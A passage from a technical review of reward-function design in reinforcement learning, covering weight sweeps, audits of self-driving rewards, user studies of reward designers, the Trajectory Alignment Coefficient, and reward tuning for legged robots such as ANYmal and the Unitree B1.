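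On rough ground with bumps of up to 15 centimetres, robots trained without the energy penalty did poorly, and adding the penalty with a weight of 0.005 helped robots follow speed commands. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have improved exploration or made it easier to learn which actions led to reward.

Top speed in simulation is also an incomplete measure of a policy. The policies trained without an energy penalty ran faster than those with a fixed one, but Mahankali and colleagues considered them too unsafe to try on the real robot. In real-world tests, a policy with a fixed penalty weight of 0.01 reached about 1.5 metres per second, and one trained with EIPO reached about 2.5.

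Lee and colleagues tested fixed weights more broadly, on 29 tasks, but they added a whole hand-written reward to the task reward instead of an energy penalty. Robots trained on the hand-written reward alone generally did better at the task than robots trained on the task reward alone. Adding the two with a fixed weight gave slightly worse results than the hand-written reward alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that the best weight varies too much between tasks for one value to suit them all. Their method, which increases the weight on the task reward whenever the robot falls behind one trained only on the hand-written reward, did best overall.

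### Why some rewards tolerate wrong weights

The sweeps differ in more than their results, which makes it hard to compare them directly.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Training runs per setting | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | One to three penalty weights | Task reward and training length | 1 | Reaching the goal within the rules |
| Selder and colleagues | One of three weights at a time | The other two weights | 1 to 7 | Buttons pressed; time on target |
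| Jeon and colleagues | Weight and form of one shaping term | Basic reward | Not stated for the sweep | Return from the basic reward |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Weight on energy | Task reward | 3 | Peak speed |

Conflict between reward terms is the best-supported explanation because it appears within single studies that kept the robot and task the same. Roy and colleagues' agents worked with many weights on looking at a marker, but with very few once they also had to avoid lava. Selder and colleagues found that their arm worked with many distance weights until they added a penalty for effort. In both cases, the new term penalized doing the task.

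The number of terms probably matters too, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of conflict, because each added term also brought a new conflict. A clearer test would add a third penalty that has as little to do with reaching the goal as looking at the marker does. If most weight combinations still worked, the number of terms alone wouldn't be the problem. Some combinations of goals may also be impossible to achieve with any weights, as with the robot that could sprint or stand but never walk.

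The results also depend on how success is defined. Roy and colleagues required their agent to stay out of lava 99% of the time, so an agent that managed 98% counted as a failure. They would have reported more successes under a looser standard. Selder and colleagues counted a button as pressed even if the arm hit it with the back of the hand, and a stricter standard would have made their reward look less tolerant.

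Finally, the studies differed in how they chose which weights to test. Jeon and colleagues tuned each shaping weight until the humanoid ran reasonably well, then varied it around that value. Selder and colleagues also started from weights that had already worked or looked promising. Roy and colleagues searched a fixed range without first finding a good combination. A sweep around a successful reward can show how far its weights can change before performance suffers, but an engineer with a new robot must first find a reward that works.

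## Audits and user studies: published reward functions and the people who write them

Researchers who sweep weights usually start with a reward that already works. Others have studied what designers produce on their own, either by examining published reward functions line by line or by watching experienced people write new ones.

### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. These include every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from venues that specialize in driving. They picked 10 of the 19 for closer study and wrote to those papers' authors for missing details.

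From this work, Knox and colleagues developed eight checks, most of which a designer can do with pencil and paper before training anything. Four of them identify definite faults. A reward function fails if it contains shaping terms that could change the best policy, ranks two drives in the opposite order from people, tolerates more risk than people do, or encourages bad behaviour that trained agents have learned. To confirm the last fault, they suggest comparing the return of an episode that contains the bad behaviour with the return of the same episode with that part edited out. If the edited episode has the lower return, the agent has probably found a loophole.

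The other four checks give warnings. The reward may leave out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort. It may count one outcome twice, as when penalties for collisions and for repair costs both apply to the same dent. The designer may have tuned it by trial and error, or published it without the details readers need to work out which behaviour it favours.

### Shaping terms without a guarantee

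Standard textbooks advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not their idea of how to achieve it. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications broke this rule by including shaping terms, two were debatable, and four had none. The terms rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalized them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel or having the turn signal on.

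Most of these habits go with good driving, but each can conflict with it. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues closely studied 8 of the 13 publications. None of the eight stated which terms were shaping terms or gave any reason to think that those terms left the best policy unchanged. Two acknowledged using shaping, and one of them reported that cars in a racing game failed to take the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

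Ordinary reward terms can also conflict with each other. A fuel penalty discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues respond that trading one thing the designer values for another can raise the total value, whereas an agent can gain shaping reward entirely at the expense of what the designer values. But this argument holds only if the weights are right, and the designers of these rewards had no systematic way to choose them.

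The figure of 13 measures how common shaping without a guarantee was, but not how much harm it did, since such shaping may still be harmless. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check compares two imagined drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Knox and colleagues estimated the undiscounted return of both drives for nine of the ten rewards, leaving out the tenth because collisions appeared to be impossible in that paper's task. The crash had the higher return under seven of the nine.

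| Task | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, paid by distance | 0.00002 for total damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, paid by speed | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, with a motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town, paid for matching a target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
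| Racing game | None | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Among pedestrians | 500 or more, rising with speed | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Intersection with a clear view | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The racing game is a special case, because nobody gets hurt in it. The other six rewards that favour the crash all include a penalty for it, but the penalty is too small. On the roundabout, a car at the ideal speed earns about 49 points per second, so it recovers the 10-point crash penalty in about a fifth of a second. The penalty would have to exceed 661 for staying parked to score higher than crashing.

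In the first row, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Such a small weight suggests a mismatch of units. Knox and colleagues describe damage as a number between 0 and 1, but the weight would make more sense if damage were measured in the thousands or millions. Even then, a single crash would have to measure more than 25 million for a parked car to score higher than one that drove and crashed.

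In all seven cases, a completed drive has at least twice the return of one that ends in a crash, because a crash ends the episode and the car loses the reward for the rest of the route. An agent that can finish safely therefore has good reason to do so, and the check doesn't predict that a trained car will crash. Problems arise when safety and progress conflict, because the crash itself subtracts almost nothing beyond the lost progress.

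### How much risk a reward accepts

The third check quantifies this trade-off by finding the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If the car crashes more often than that, staying parked has the higher expected return.

Suppose that a completed drive has a return of 10, a crash has a return of −20 and staying parked has a return of 0. If the car completes the drive with probability p, driving has an expected return of

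10p − 20(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 2/3. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked at any crash rate below one in three. A crash seems to carry a heavy penalty here, since it costs twice as much as a completed drive earns, yet no sane passenger would accept the result. For a limit of one crash in 10,000 drives, the return of a crash would have to be about −100,000.

To compare reward functions with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into distance. In the example, the car completes two drives for every crash, and the drive that ends in a crash covers half the route. The car therefore travels 2.5 routes per crash, or 2.5 kilometres if the route is one kilometre long.

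They applied this to the two rewards that had passed the previous check. The reward for driving among pedestrians favours driving as long as the car covers at least 1.02 kilometres per crash, or about one crash in 26 trips of 40 metres. (The appendix gives the return of this crash as −516, but the paper's formula gives −2,342, and only the latter gives 1.02 kilometres.) The reward for the intersection favours driving even with a crash every 0.11 kilometres, or one in six crossings.

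Knox and colleagues used crash statistics to estimate roughly how often legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash. Their estimate implies about one crash every 2,000 kilometres. A car could crash 2,000 times as often and still score as acceptable under even the stricter of the two rewards.

The comparison is rough. The human figures count only crashes reported to the police, while the first reward penalizes any contact with a pedestrian or obstacle, by a car that averages less than five kilometres per hour. The result also depends on how one scores the parked car. Its return of −120 consists entirely of time penalties accumulated during a two-minute time limit. If the car got 0 for not setting out, as Knox and colleagues assume for the highway task, staying parked would score higher than even a successful drive, which has a return of −31. These problems could change the factor of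 2,000 considerably, but they are unlikely to eliminate the difference.

A realistic crash penalty might stop an unskilled agent from driving at all. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues recommend starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or phasing the penalty in. Either way, the designer has to know the penalty's true value.

They suggest finding it by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip were worth $20, a crash that killed one person would cancel out the value of 580,000 trips. This sets the ratio between the two weights without tuning. Some outcomes, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late, are harder to price.

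### How the designers chose their weights

Eight of the ten author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the trained car behaved well enough. The practice extends beyond driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward the same way.

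Trial and error does catch gross failures. Knox and colleagues found nothing in the driving papers as blatant as a boat going in circles, and think tuning had probably removed such behaviour before publication. They worry that designers adjust a reward to suit one algorithm, training time and environment, then use it with others. In particular, they suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, which gives it more time to find faults in the reward.

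Only one of the ten papers fully specified its agent's problem by stating the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without all four, readers often can't tell which behaviour has the highest return. For instance, a penalty of 0.1 per step subtracts ten times as much per minute at ten steps per second as at one step per second.

All 19 publications concern driving and date from 2017 to 2020, so the audit can't show how common these faults are in other fields or in current work.

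### Scripted policies on HumanoidBench

A test from October 2026 applies similar reasoning to walking robots. HumanoidBench is a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid. Its reference reward for walking multiplies three factors: upright posture, forward speed close to one metre per second, and low motor effort. For crawling, the posture factor requires the body to stay low inside a tunnel.

As part of a larger study of rewards written by language models, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared this reward with human judgement. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned at least 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Training can produce strange gaits even under a good reward, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hops facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earned about as much as the 9 trained policies.

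Nobody trained the scripted policies, so their high returns must come from the reward. This is a variant of Knox and colleagues' second check, which is to find a behaviour that people would reject and see how the reward scores it. The backward hop also shows that the reward has no term for which way the robot faces, a gap that no change of weights could correct.

Two of the researchers were the only raters, but that matters little here because few people would call hopping backwards a natural walk. A designer who cares only about moving a load, though, might not mind how the robot does it.

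### A reward that suits only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues needed a task small enough to try thousands of rewards, so that they could measure how much a reward depends on the algorithm a designer used to tune it. They adapted Singh and colleagues' grid world of food and water, now known as Hungry-Thirsty. The agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and once thirsty it cannot eat until it drinks.

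A reward in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and dropped the rewards that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and ranked the rewards by the total time the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again.

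They compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of reward pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Ignoring ties, they agreed on only 53.5% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much an agent learns from each new experience, gave a correlation of 0.11. With one reward function, agents spent a total of about 94,000 training steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

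Switching to a different algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms on 107 rewards written by human experts. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, a reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed to about 139,000 against 15,000, as expected for a case chosen for being extreme.

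Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Each score is an average over only ten agents, and if many rewards are about equally good, small random differences will change their ranking. The discount factor also affects more than training, because it changes which behaviour has the highest return. Even so, a designer who tunes weights with one set-up shouldn't expect them to remain the best in another.

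### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to design a reward for the same task. The participants came from four US research universities and had used or studied reinforcement learning. They included one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and they trained agents and thought aloud as they worked. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a grid of 36 squares, so the remaining 18 got a grid of 16.

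The participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions. All but one added reward shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so more than half of the participants had written a reward that failed in at least some layouts. The test is strict, since a reward fails even if its best policy is only slightly worse than the task's best policy.

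One participant's reward function shows how the layout matters. It gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but rarely thirsty, so it earns close to 0.5 per step.

After a drink, the agent has ten steps on average before it gets thirsty again. If the food is three steps away, it can spend about seven steps eating at 1 point each. Counting the walk there and back, it earns roughly 0.65 points per step, so leaving the water is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, the agent usually gets thirsty before it arrives, and it averages only about four steps of eating per trip. It then earns about 0.4 points per step and does better by staying at the water. As in the case reports, the agent collects a bonus for a sub-goal, but here the same weights fail only in some layouts.

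The recordings suggest why such mistakes are common. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by ranking how good each state seemed. Typically, they gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, and values in between to the other two states. The ranking may be sensible, but an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, so it also matters how long it can remain in each state. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this. One of them pointed out that if being hungry but not thirsty earned a positive reward, the agent would stay at the water collecting points instead of searching for food.

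Booth and colleagues also report that, of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted their reward. A reward counted as overfitted if the same person had tried and rejected another that did better by a set margin with at least one of three standard algorithms. The margin was 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of four per 200-step episode.

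That standard is easy to fail, because if the three algorithms rank four rewards independently, a given reward will come first under all three only one time in 64. The test also leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, under which the final reward may well have been the best. Some individual cases are still hard to explain this way. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the standard algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031.

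The finding about invalid rewards is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on any learning algorithm. It is less certain whether it carries over to robots. An hour is short, and a robotics engineer would watch the agent in many more situations before settling on a reward. But the task had only four numbers to set and no motors, friction or falls to consider.

### Scoring a reward against human preferences

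Software can add up rewards for designers who misjudge the totals. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of what an agent saw and did over an episode. A person who knows the task ranks several trajectories from best to worst, and the computer ranks them by their return under the proposed reward. The coefficient is Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings.

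If P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree, then, without ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

Their example again uses a car. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. The fourth item is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 4, so it ranks above staying parked under the reward function, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

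Changing the return of a crash to −100 would lower the gamble's expected return to −1 and raise the coefficient to a perfect 1. But the reward would still favour driving with a 5% chance of a crash over staying parked, because the drive's expected return would be 4.5. The coefficient can reveal only disagreements that appear in the ranked examples, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend examples that differ widely in behaviour.

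The measure requires no training and doesn't change if the designer multiplies all the weights by the same positive number. For tasks without an end, it also stays the same under potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, both with and without it. Without it, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than guessing. With it, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% if they also saw a chart of the two rankings. Their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.2 to about 1.9 on a seven-point scale.

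The set-up favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own measure of success, which also determined which reward was better. A real expert would be less consistent. The participants were also given the ranking, so the time they saved doesn't account for the time needed to produce one.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave participants the harder problem of choosing all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and marked the better clip in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, and whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return of every clip. Six of the 11 participants also saw the coefficient.

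The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average when the person had the coefficient, compared with 20% when they didn't. Participants who had the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload.

The individual results behind these averages were close to all or nothing. The five people without the coefficient had a mean success rate of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. If the standard error is across participants, one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. If one more of the five had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled. The effect is statistically significant by the researchers' test, but its size is very uncertain.

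The coefficient also saved little work. Participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues conclude that tuning by hand remains laborious, and then train a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient.

Neither study tested the usual practice of training an agent, watching it and revising the reward. The first used rewards that already existed, and participants in the second could not train and watch an agent before submitting. Practitioners who can do so might need the coefficient less, or might use it to avoid training on rewards that are clearly wrong. The research also comes from a small group of people. Knox worked on the driving audit, the study of 30 experts and the first of the two coefficient studies. Two of the three user studies also used the same grid world.

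### One reward for each environment

Designers usually want a single reward for every situation the robot will meet, but a weight that improves its behavior in one situation can worsen it in another, as with the Hungry-Thirsty rewards that worked in one layout and failed in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combines these rewards by computer.

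Suppose a garden robot loses 1 point for each metre it travels and g extra points for each metre of grass it crosses. In the first garden, the direct route is 10 metres long, including 2 metres of grass, and the route around the grass is 14 metres. The owner wants the robot to go around, so g must be above 2. In the second garden, the direct route is the same but the route around is 20 metres. The owner is happy for the robot to cut across, so g must be below 5.

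A designer who sees only the first garden might choose a weight of 10, and one who sees only the second might choose 1. Each weight fails in the other garden, and their average, 5.5, fails in the second. But the first choice is evidence that g is above 2, and the second is evidence that g is below 5, so together they suggest a value between 2 and 5, which works in both gardens.

This way of reading a reward comes from inverse reward design, a method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The method infers which true rewards would make the resulting behaviour good in the designer's original environment. Usually many would, and the method keeps all of them as possibilities. In their example, a designer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross ordinary terrain, and the robot later comes across lava. If the robot takes her reward literally, it may drive into the lava, because the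 reward gives lava an arbitrary value. Inverse reward design instead treats her reward as evidence about ordinary terrain, which leaves the value of lava unknown and gives the robot a reason to go round it.

Ratner and colleagues ran a user study with grid-world navigation tasks, comparing designing a separate reward for each environment with designing one reward for all environments jointly. They report that people using the separate method worked faster, found the task easier and produced better solutions. Everyone used the separate method first, so practice may have improved their results with the joint method, in which case the reported advantage would be an underestimate.

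The method still depends on which environments the designer looks at. To address this, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the computer propose environments in which the current reward may produce the wrong behaviour. He and Dragan asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for a simplified driving task over four rounds. Because they had no true reward to compare against, they judged the results by counting seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The experts could not use these criteria as reward terms. Such a list allows an independent check on the weights, but only for the failures that someone thought to include.

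## Engineering reports: tuning weights for real robots

Thirty experts who had an hour to choose four numbers for a reward function often chose badly. Teams that put learned controllers on real robots have more numbers to choose, but they can spend days adjusting them and watch how the robot behaves in the laboratory. Many of these teams succeed, especially with legged robots.

### From days of tuning to minutes of training

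In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained policies in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, and ran them on the real machine. When given random commands, one policy missed the commanded speed by 0.143 metres per second on average. The best existing hand-designed controller missed it by 0.231 and used about 25% more power. Another policy reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above ANYmal's previous record. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried, including one almost upside down.

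Someone who understood both the task and reinforcement learning needed about two days to design and tune the reward and starting positions for walking. The recovery policy took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was as simple as the other tasks, but the team revised the reward several times to prevent hard impacts, fast leg swings and blows to fragile parts. Hwangbo and colleagues also attribute the longer time to inexperience, because the person who trained this policy had never worked with a real robot.

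Tuning a reward was still quicker than developing a conventional controller, which by their account typically takes engineers months and has to be repeated for every new manoeuvre. The learned policies also kept working for more than three months without changes, even though the robot's load varied by about two kilograms and one new drive had a spring three times as stiff as the original.

A typical training run took around four hours on an ordinary computer, so two days leave time for about a dozen consecutive runs. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of ANYmals at once on a single graphics card and trained a policy for stairs and rough ground in under 20 minutes. At that speed, engineers can do more than 140 runs in two days and test far more weights, although they still have to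 decide which ones.

Rudin and colleagues used a reward with nine terms. Following the commanded speed perfectly earns 1 per second, and following the commanded turn earns 0.5. Penalties apply to vertical speed, rolling and pitching, joint motion, torque, abrupt commands and collisions. The last term rewards longer steps because they look better. They multiplied each weight by the length of a time step, so the reward per second doesn't depend on how often the controller acts.

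The simulated robots always learned to trot, but they often dragged a leg or held their bodies much too high or too low. Rudin and colleagues tuned the weights until these faults disappeared, and the real ANYmal walked up and down stairs using the resulting policy. Changing the reward weights could not fix the robot's unreliable map of the ground, so they limited the commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second.

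The reward used the same weights on every terrain, and on stairs two of its terms conflict. If each stair is 20 centimetres high and 30 deep, a robot moving forward at 0.75 metres per second rises at 0.5 metres per second. The penalty for vertical speed, 4 times its square, is then 1 per second, which cancels the entire reward for following the speed command. Based on those two terms alone, the robot would do best to move forward at about 0.46 metres per second. In simulation, it climbed such stairs nearly every time at a commanded speed of 0.75 metres per second. But the test only checked that it got across without its body touching anything, so a robot that moved slower than commanded would also have passed.

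Later rewards have often been longer. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) cites work on parkour with ANYmal in which the reward has as many as 16 terms and 11 distinct values to choose. Bohlinger and Peters (2026) used a reward with 23 terms.

### Bounded rewards for following commands

Rudin and colleagues and Bohlinger and Peters reward speed tracking with the same formula:

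exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25)

The table compares it with a simpler choice, a penalty equal to the squared error.

| Speed error (metres per second) | Squared-error penalty | Exponential reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −4.00 | 0.00 |

The squared penalty has no limit, so a robot that stumbles at the wrong speed early in training may score higher by ending the episode early. The exponential reward stays between 0 and 1, so it gives the robot no reason to end the episode early, and it can't outweigh the safety penalties by growing without limit. It also gives the robot no incentive to sprint, because exceeding the commanded speed lowers the reward.

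However, the exponential reward provides almost no guidance when the error is large. A robot that cuts its error from 2 metres per second to 1.5 gains about a ten-thousandth of a point. The reward also gives a high score to a robot that ignores slow commands. If the command is 0.25 metres per second, standing still earns 0.78 and perfect walking adds only 0.22. Standing still therefore scores higher overall whenever the penalties for walking exceed 0.22.

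Kim, Kim and Park (2023) may have run into this problem in *Automated Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*. In simulation, they varied the weights on speed tracking and torque for a 25-kilogram ANYmal and a 260-kilogram quadruped of their own design. At the lowest speed weight, 2, the heavy robot learned to stand still whatever the torque weight. They explain that a heavy robot needs a lot of torque to walk, so it learns to stop when the reward favours low torque.

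That can't be the whole explanation, because the torque weights went down to 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively no penalty. Their tracking formula may have contributed. As published, it decreases much more slowly as the tracking error grows than the one in the table, so a robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second still gets 78% of the tracking reward. Walking perfectly earns only 0.44 more than standing still at a weight of 2, which a small penalty elsewhere could cancel, and 2.65 more at a weight of 12, the highest they tried.

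### Phasing in penalties and clipping the total

A bounded tracking reward doesn't stop the other penalties from overwhelming a beginner. Bohlinger and Peters deal with this by phasing the penalties in with their curriculum coefficient, c, and clipping negative sums:

reward = max(tracking + c × (alive bonus − penalties), 0) + c × second alive bonus

Suppose a beginner earns 0.5 per step for tracking and has penalties of 6 at full strength. Ignoring the small alive bonuses, it would lose 5.5 per step if the penalties applied in full from the start. With c at 0, the penalties don't apply, so it keeps the 0.5 and can improve its walking. By the time c reaches 1, it may earn 2.5 for tracking and have penalties of only 1, for a net reward of 1.5.

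The curriculum helps the robot reach a good gait, but the full penalties still determine which behaviour earns the most reward at the end. If that behaviour is standing still, a robot that has learned to walk earns more reward by stopping once the full penalties apply.

The coefficient may also rise faster than the robot improves. With c at 0.2, the beginner's sum would be −0.7, which the clip would raise to 0. As c approaches 1, Bohlinger and Peters also lower the body height at which an episode ends, from 80% of normal to 0. A fall therefore ends the episode early in training, when there are hardly any penalties to escape, but no longer does so once the penalties are large.

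Clipping can also give a higher reward for one violent jolt than for two moderate ones, even though the violent jolt may do more damage to a real robot. Suppose that a robot earns 3 for tracking in each of two steps and incurs penalties totalling 8. Without a clip, its total reward is −2 however the penalties are divided between the steps. If each step's reward is clipped at zero, an even split gives a total of 0, because the −1 in each step becomes 0. If all 8 fall in one step, the robot gets 0 for that step but keeps the 3 from the other. Squaring the penalties normally discourages jolts, but once a step's sum is below zero, a worse jolt doesn't lower the reward any further.

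### Carrying weights to another robot

The robots in Bohlinger and Peters' collection have between 6 and 34 motors. If the reward added up the squared torques, the robot with 34 motors would get almost six times the penalty of the one with 6 for the same torque in each motor. Bohlinger and Peters therefore average the joint terms over the joints and the foot terms over the feet. Other terms adjust to the robot's size, such as the penalty for short steps, which applies when a foot is in the air for less than 0.4 seconds times a size factor.

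This lets one set of weights be used for 50 simulated robots, but it also reduces the penalty for a fault in a single joint when a robot has many joints. A joint that overshoots its limit by 0.05 radians reduces the reward by 0.33 on a robot with 6 joints and by 0.06 on one with 34, although the overshoot may be just as harmful to the hardware.

Rudin and colleagues tried the reward they had developed for the ANYmal C on four other simulated robots and reported what they had to change.

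| Robot | Main difference from the ANYmal C | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal B | Different joints and dynamics, similar size | None |
| ANYmal C with an arm | About 20% heavier | None |
| Unitree A1 | A quarter of the weight, different legs | Smaller torque penalty |
| Cassie | Two legs instead of four | New term for standing on one foot |

The weights carried over to similar robots, but the much smaller A1 needed a new weight for the torque penalty, and a two-legged robot needed a new reward term. The team also changed the A1's motor model, controller settings and normal joint positions.

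A reward that works with one training algorithm can be unsuitable for another, even on the same robot. *FastTD3* (2025), which introduces a fast training algorithm for humanoids, reports that FastTD3 and PPO produced notably different gaits under the same reward. The team had to strengthen the penalties to get a smoother gait from FastTD3. It also tuned the reward for its experiments on a real humanoid, the Booster T1. The difference between algorithms agrees with Booth and colleagues' grid-world results.

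A policy can also fail on a real robot because the simulator is inaccurate, and an engineer who sees only the failure might blame the reward weights. Hwangbo and colleagues used a neural network, trained on measurements from the real robot, to predict how ANYmal's motors would respond to commands. When they repeated the training with two simpler motor models and otherwise the same procedure, neither of the resulting policies could take a single step on the real robot without falling. The team had spent more than a week tuning one of those simpler models, longer than it took to tune the walking reward.

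### Fewer weights to choose

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) keeps only essential reward terms, unlike the 23-term reward. Training a humanoid to walk on rough ground while withstanding pushes takes 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The paper argues that a short reward makes it easier to search other settings quickly and find out which ones matter on the real robot. But the training also relies on fast algorithms and a curriculum for how abruptly commands may change, so the short reward isn't the only reason it is fast.

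Recorded movements can also replace some hand-written terms, although they don't necessarily remove the weights. Ishihara and colleagues cite a two-legged robot that learned to imitate human movement. Its reward had four objectives, and its designers still had to tune their weights.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong let the weights change during training. Their method, called ROGER, asks the designer for physical limits instead of weights. For a walking robot, these are the largest acceptable sideways tilt (roll) and forward or backward tilt (pitch). At each step, it calculates

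Δ = (roll / roll limit)² + (pitch / pitch limit)²

and caps the result at 1. The weight on forward speed is 1 − Δ, and the two tilt penalties share a weight of Δ in proportion to what each contributes. With both limits at 10 degrees, the weights are as follows.

| Roll | Pitch | Weight on speed | Weight on roll | Weight on pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5° | 0° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
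| 8° | 0° | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 8° | 6° | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

In practice, ROGER uses estimates of the tilt from recent episodes, with a margin for random variation. As the robot approaches a limit, it gets less reward for going faster and a larger penalty for tilting. If p is a single penalty, scaled so that its limit is 1, the reward for moving at speed v is v(1 − p²) − p³. This formula is fixed but nonlinear, so, like the squared energy penalty in the walking example, it could make a compromise optimal even if no fixed weights would select it.

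After 500 episodes, a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram quadruped, walked at about 0.6 metres per second with ROGER and 0.3 with the best fixed penalties from a grid search. (The paper calls this a 50% improvement, but the rounded figures imply that the speed doubled.) Both methods kept the tilt within about 10 degrees almost all the time. A robot rewarded only for speed was as fast as the one trained with ROGER but tilted by more than 30 degrees.

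They then trained a real B1 from scratch. In all five trials, each lasting almost an hour, the robot learned to walk without falling, and it reached 0.3 metres per second after about 40 minutes. It wore slack safety ropes attached to a wheeled frame, which it dragged along. The task was simpler than most of those above because the reward had only three terms and the controller generated a rhythm for eight joints. The robot learned to take short, low steps, which are safer during random exploration but probably less efficient.

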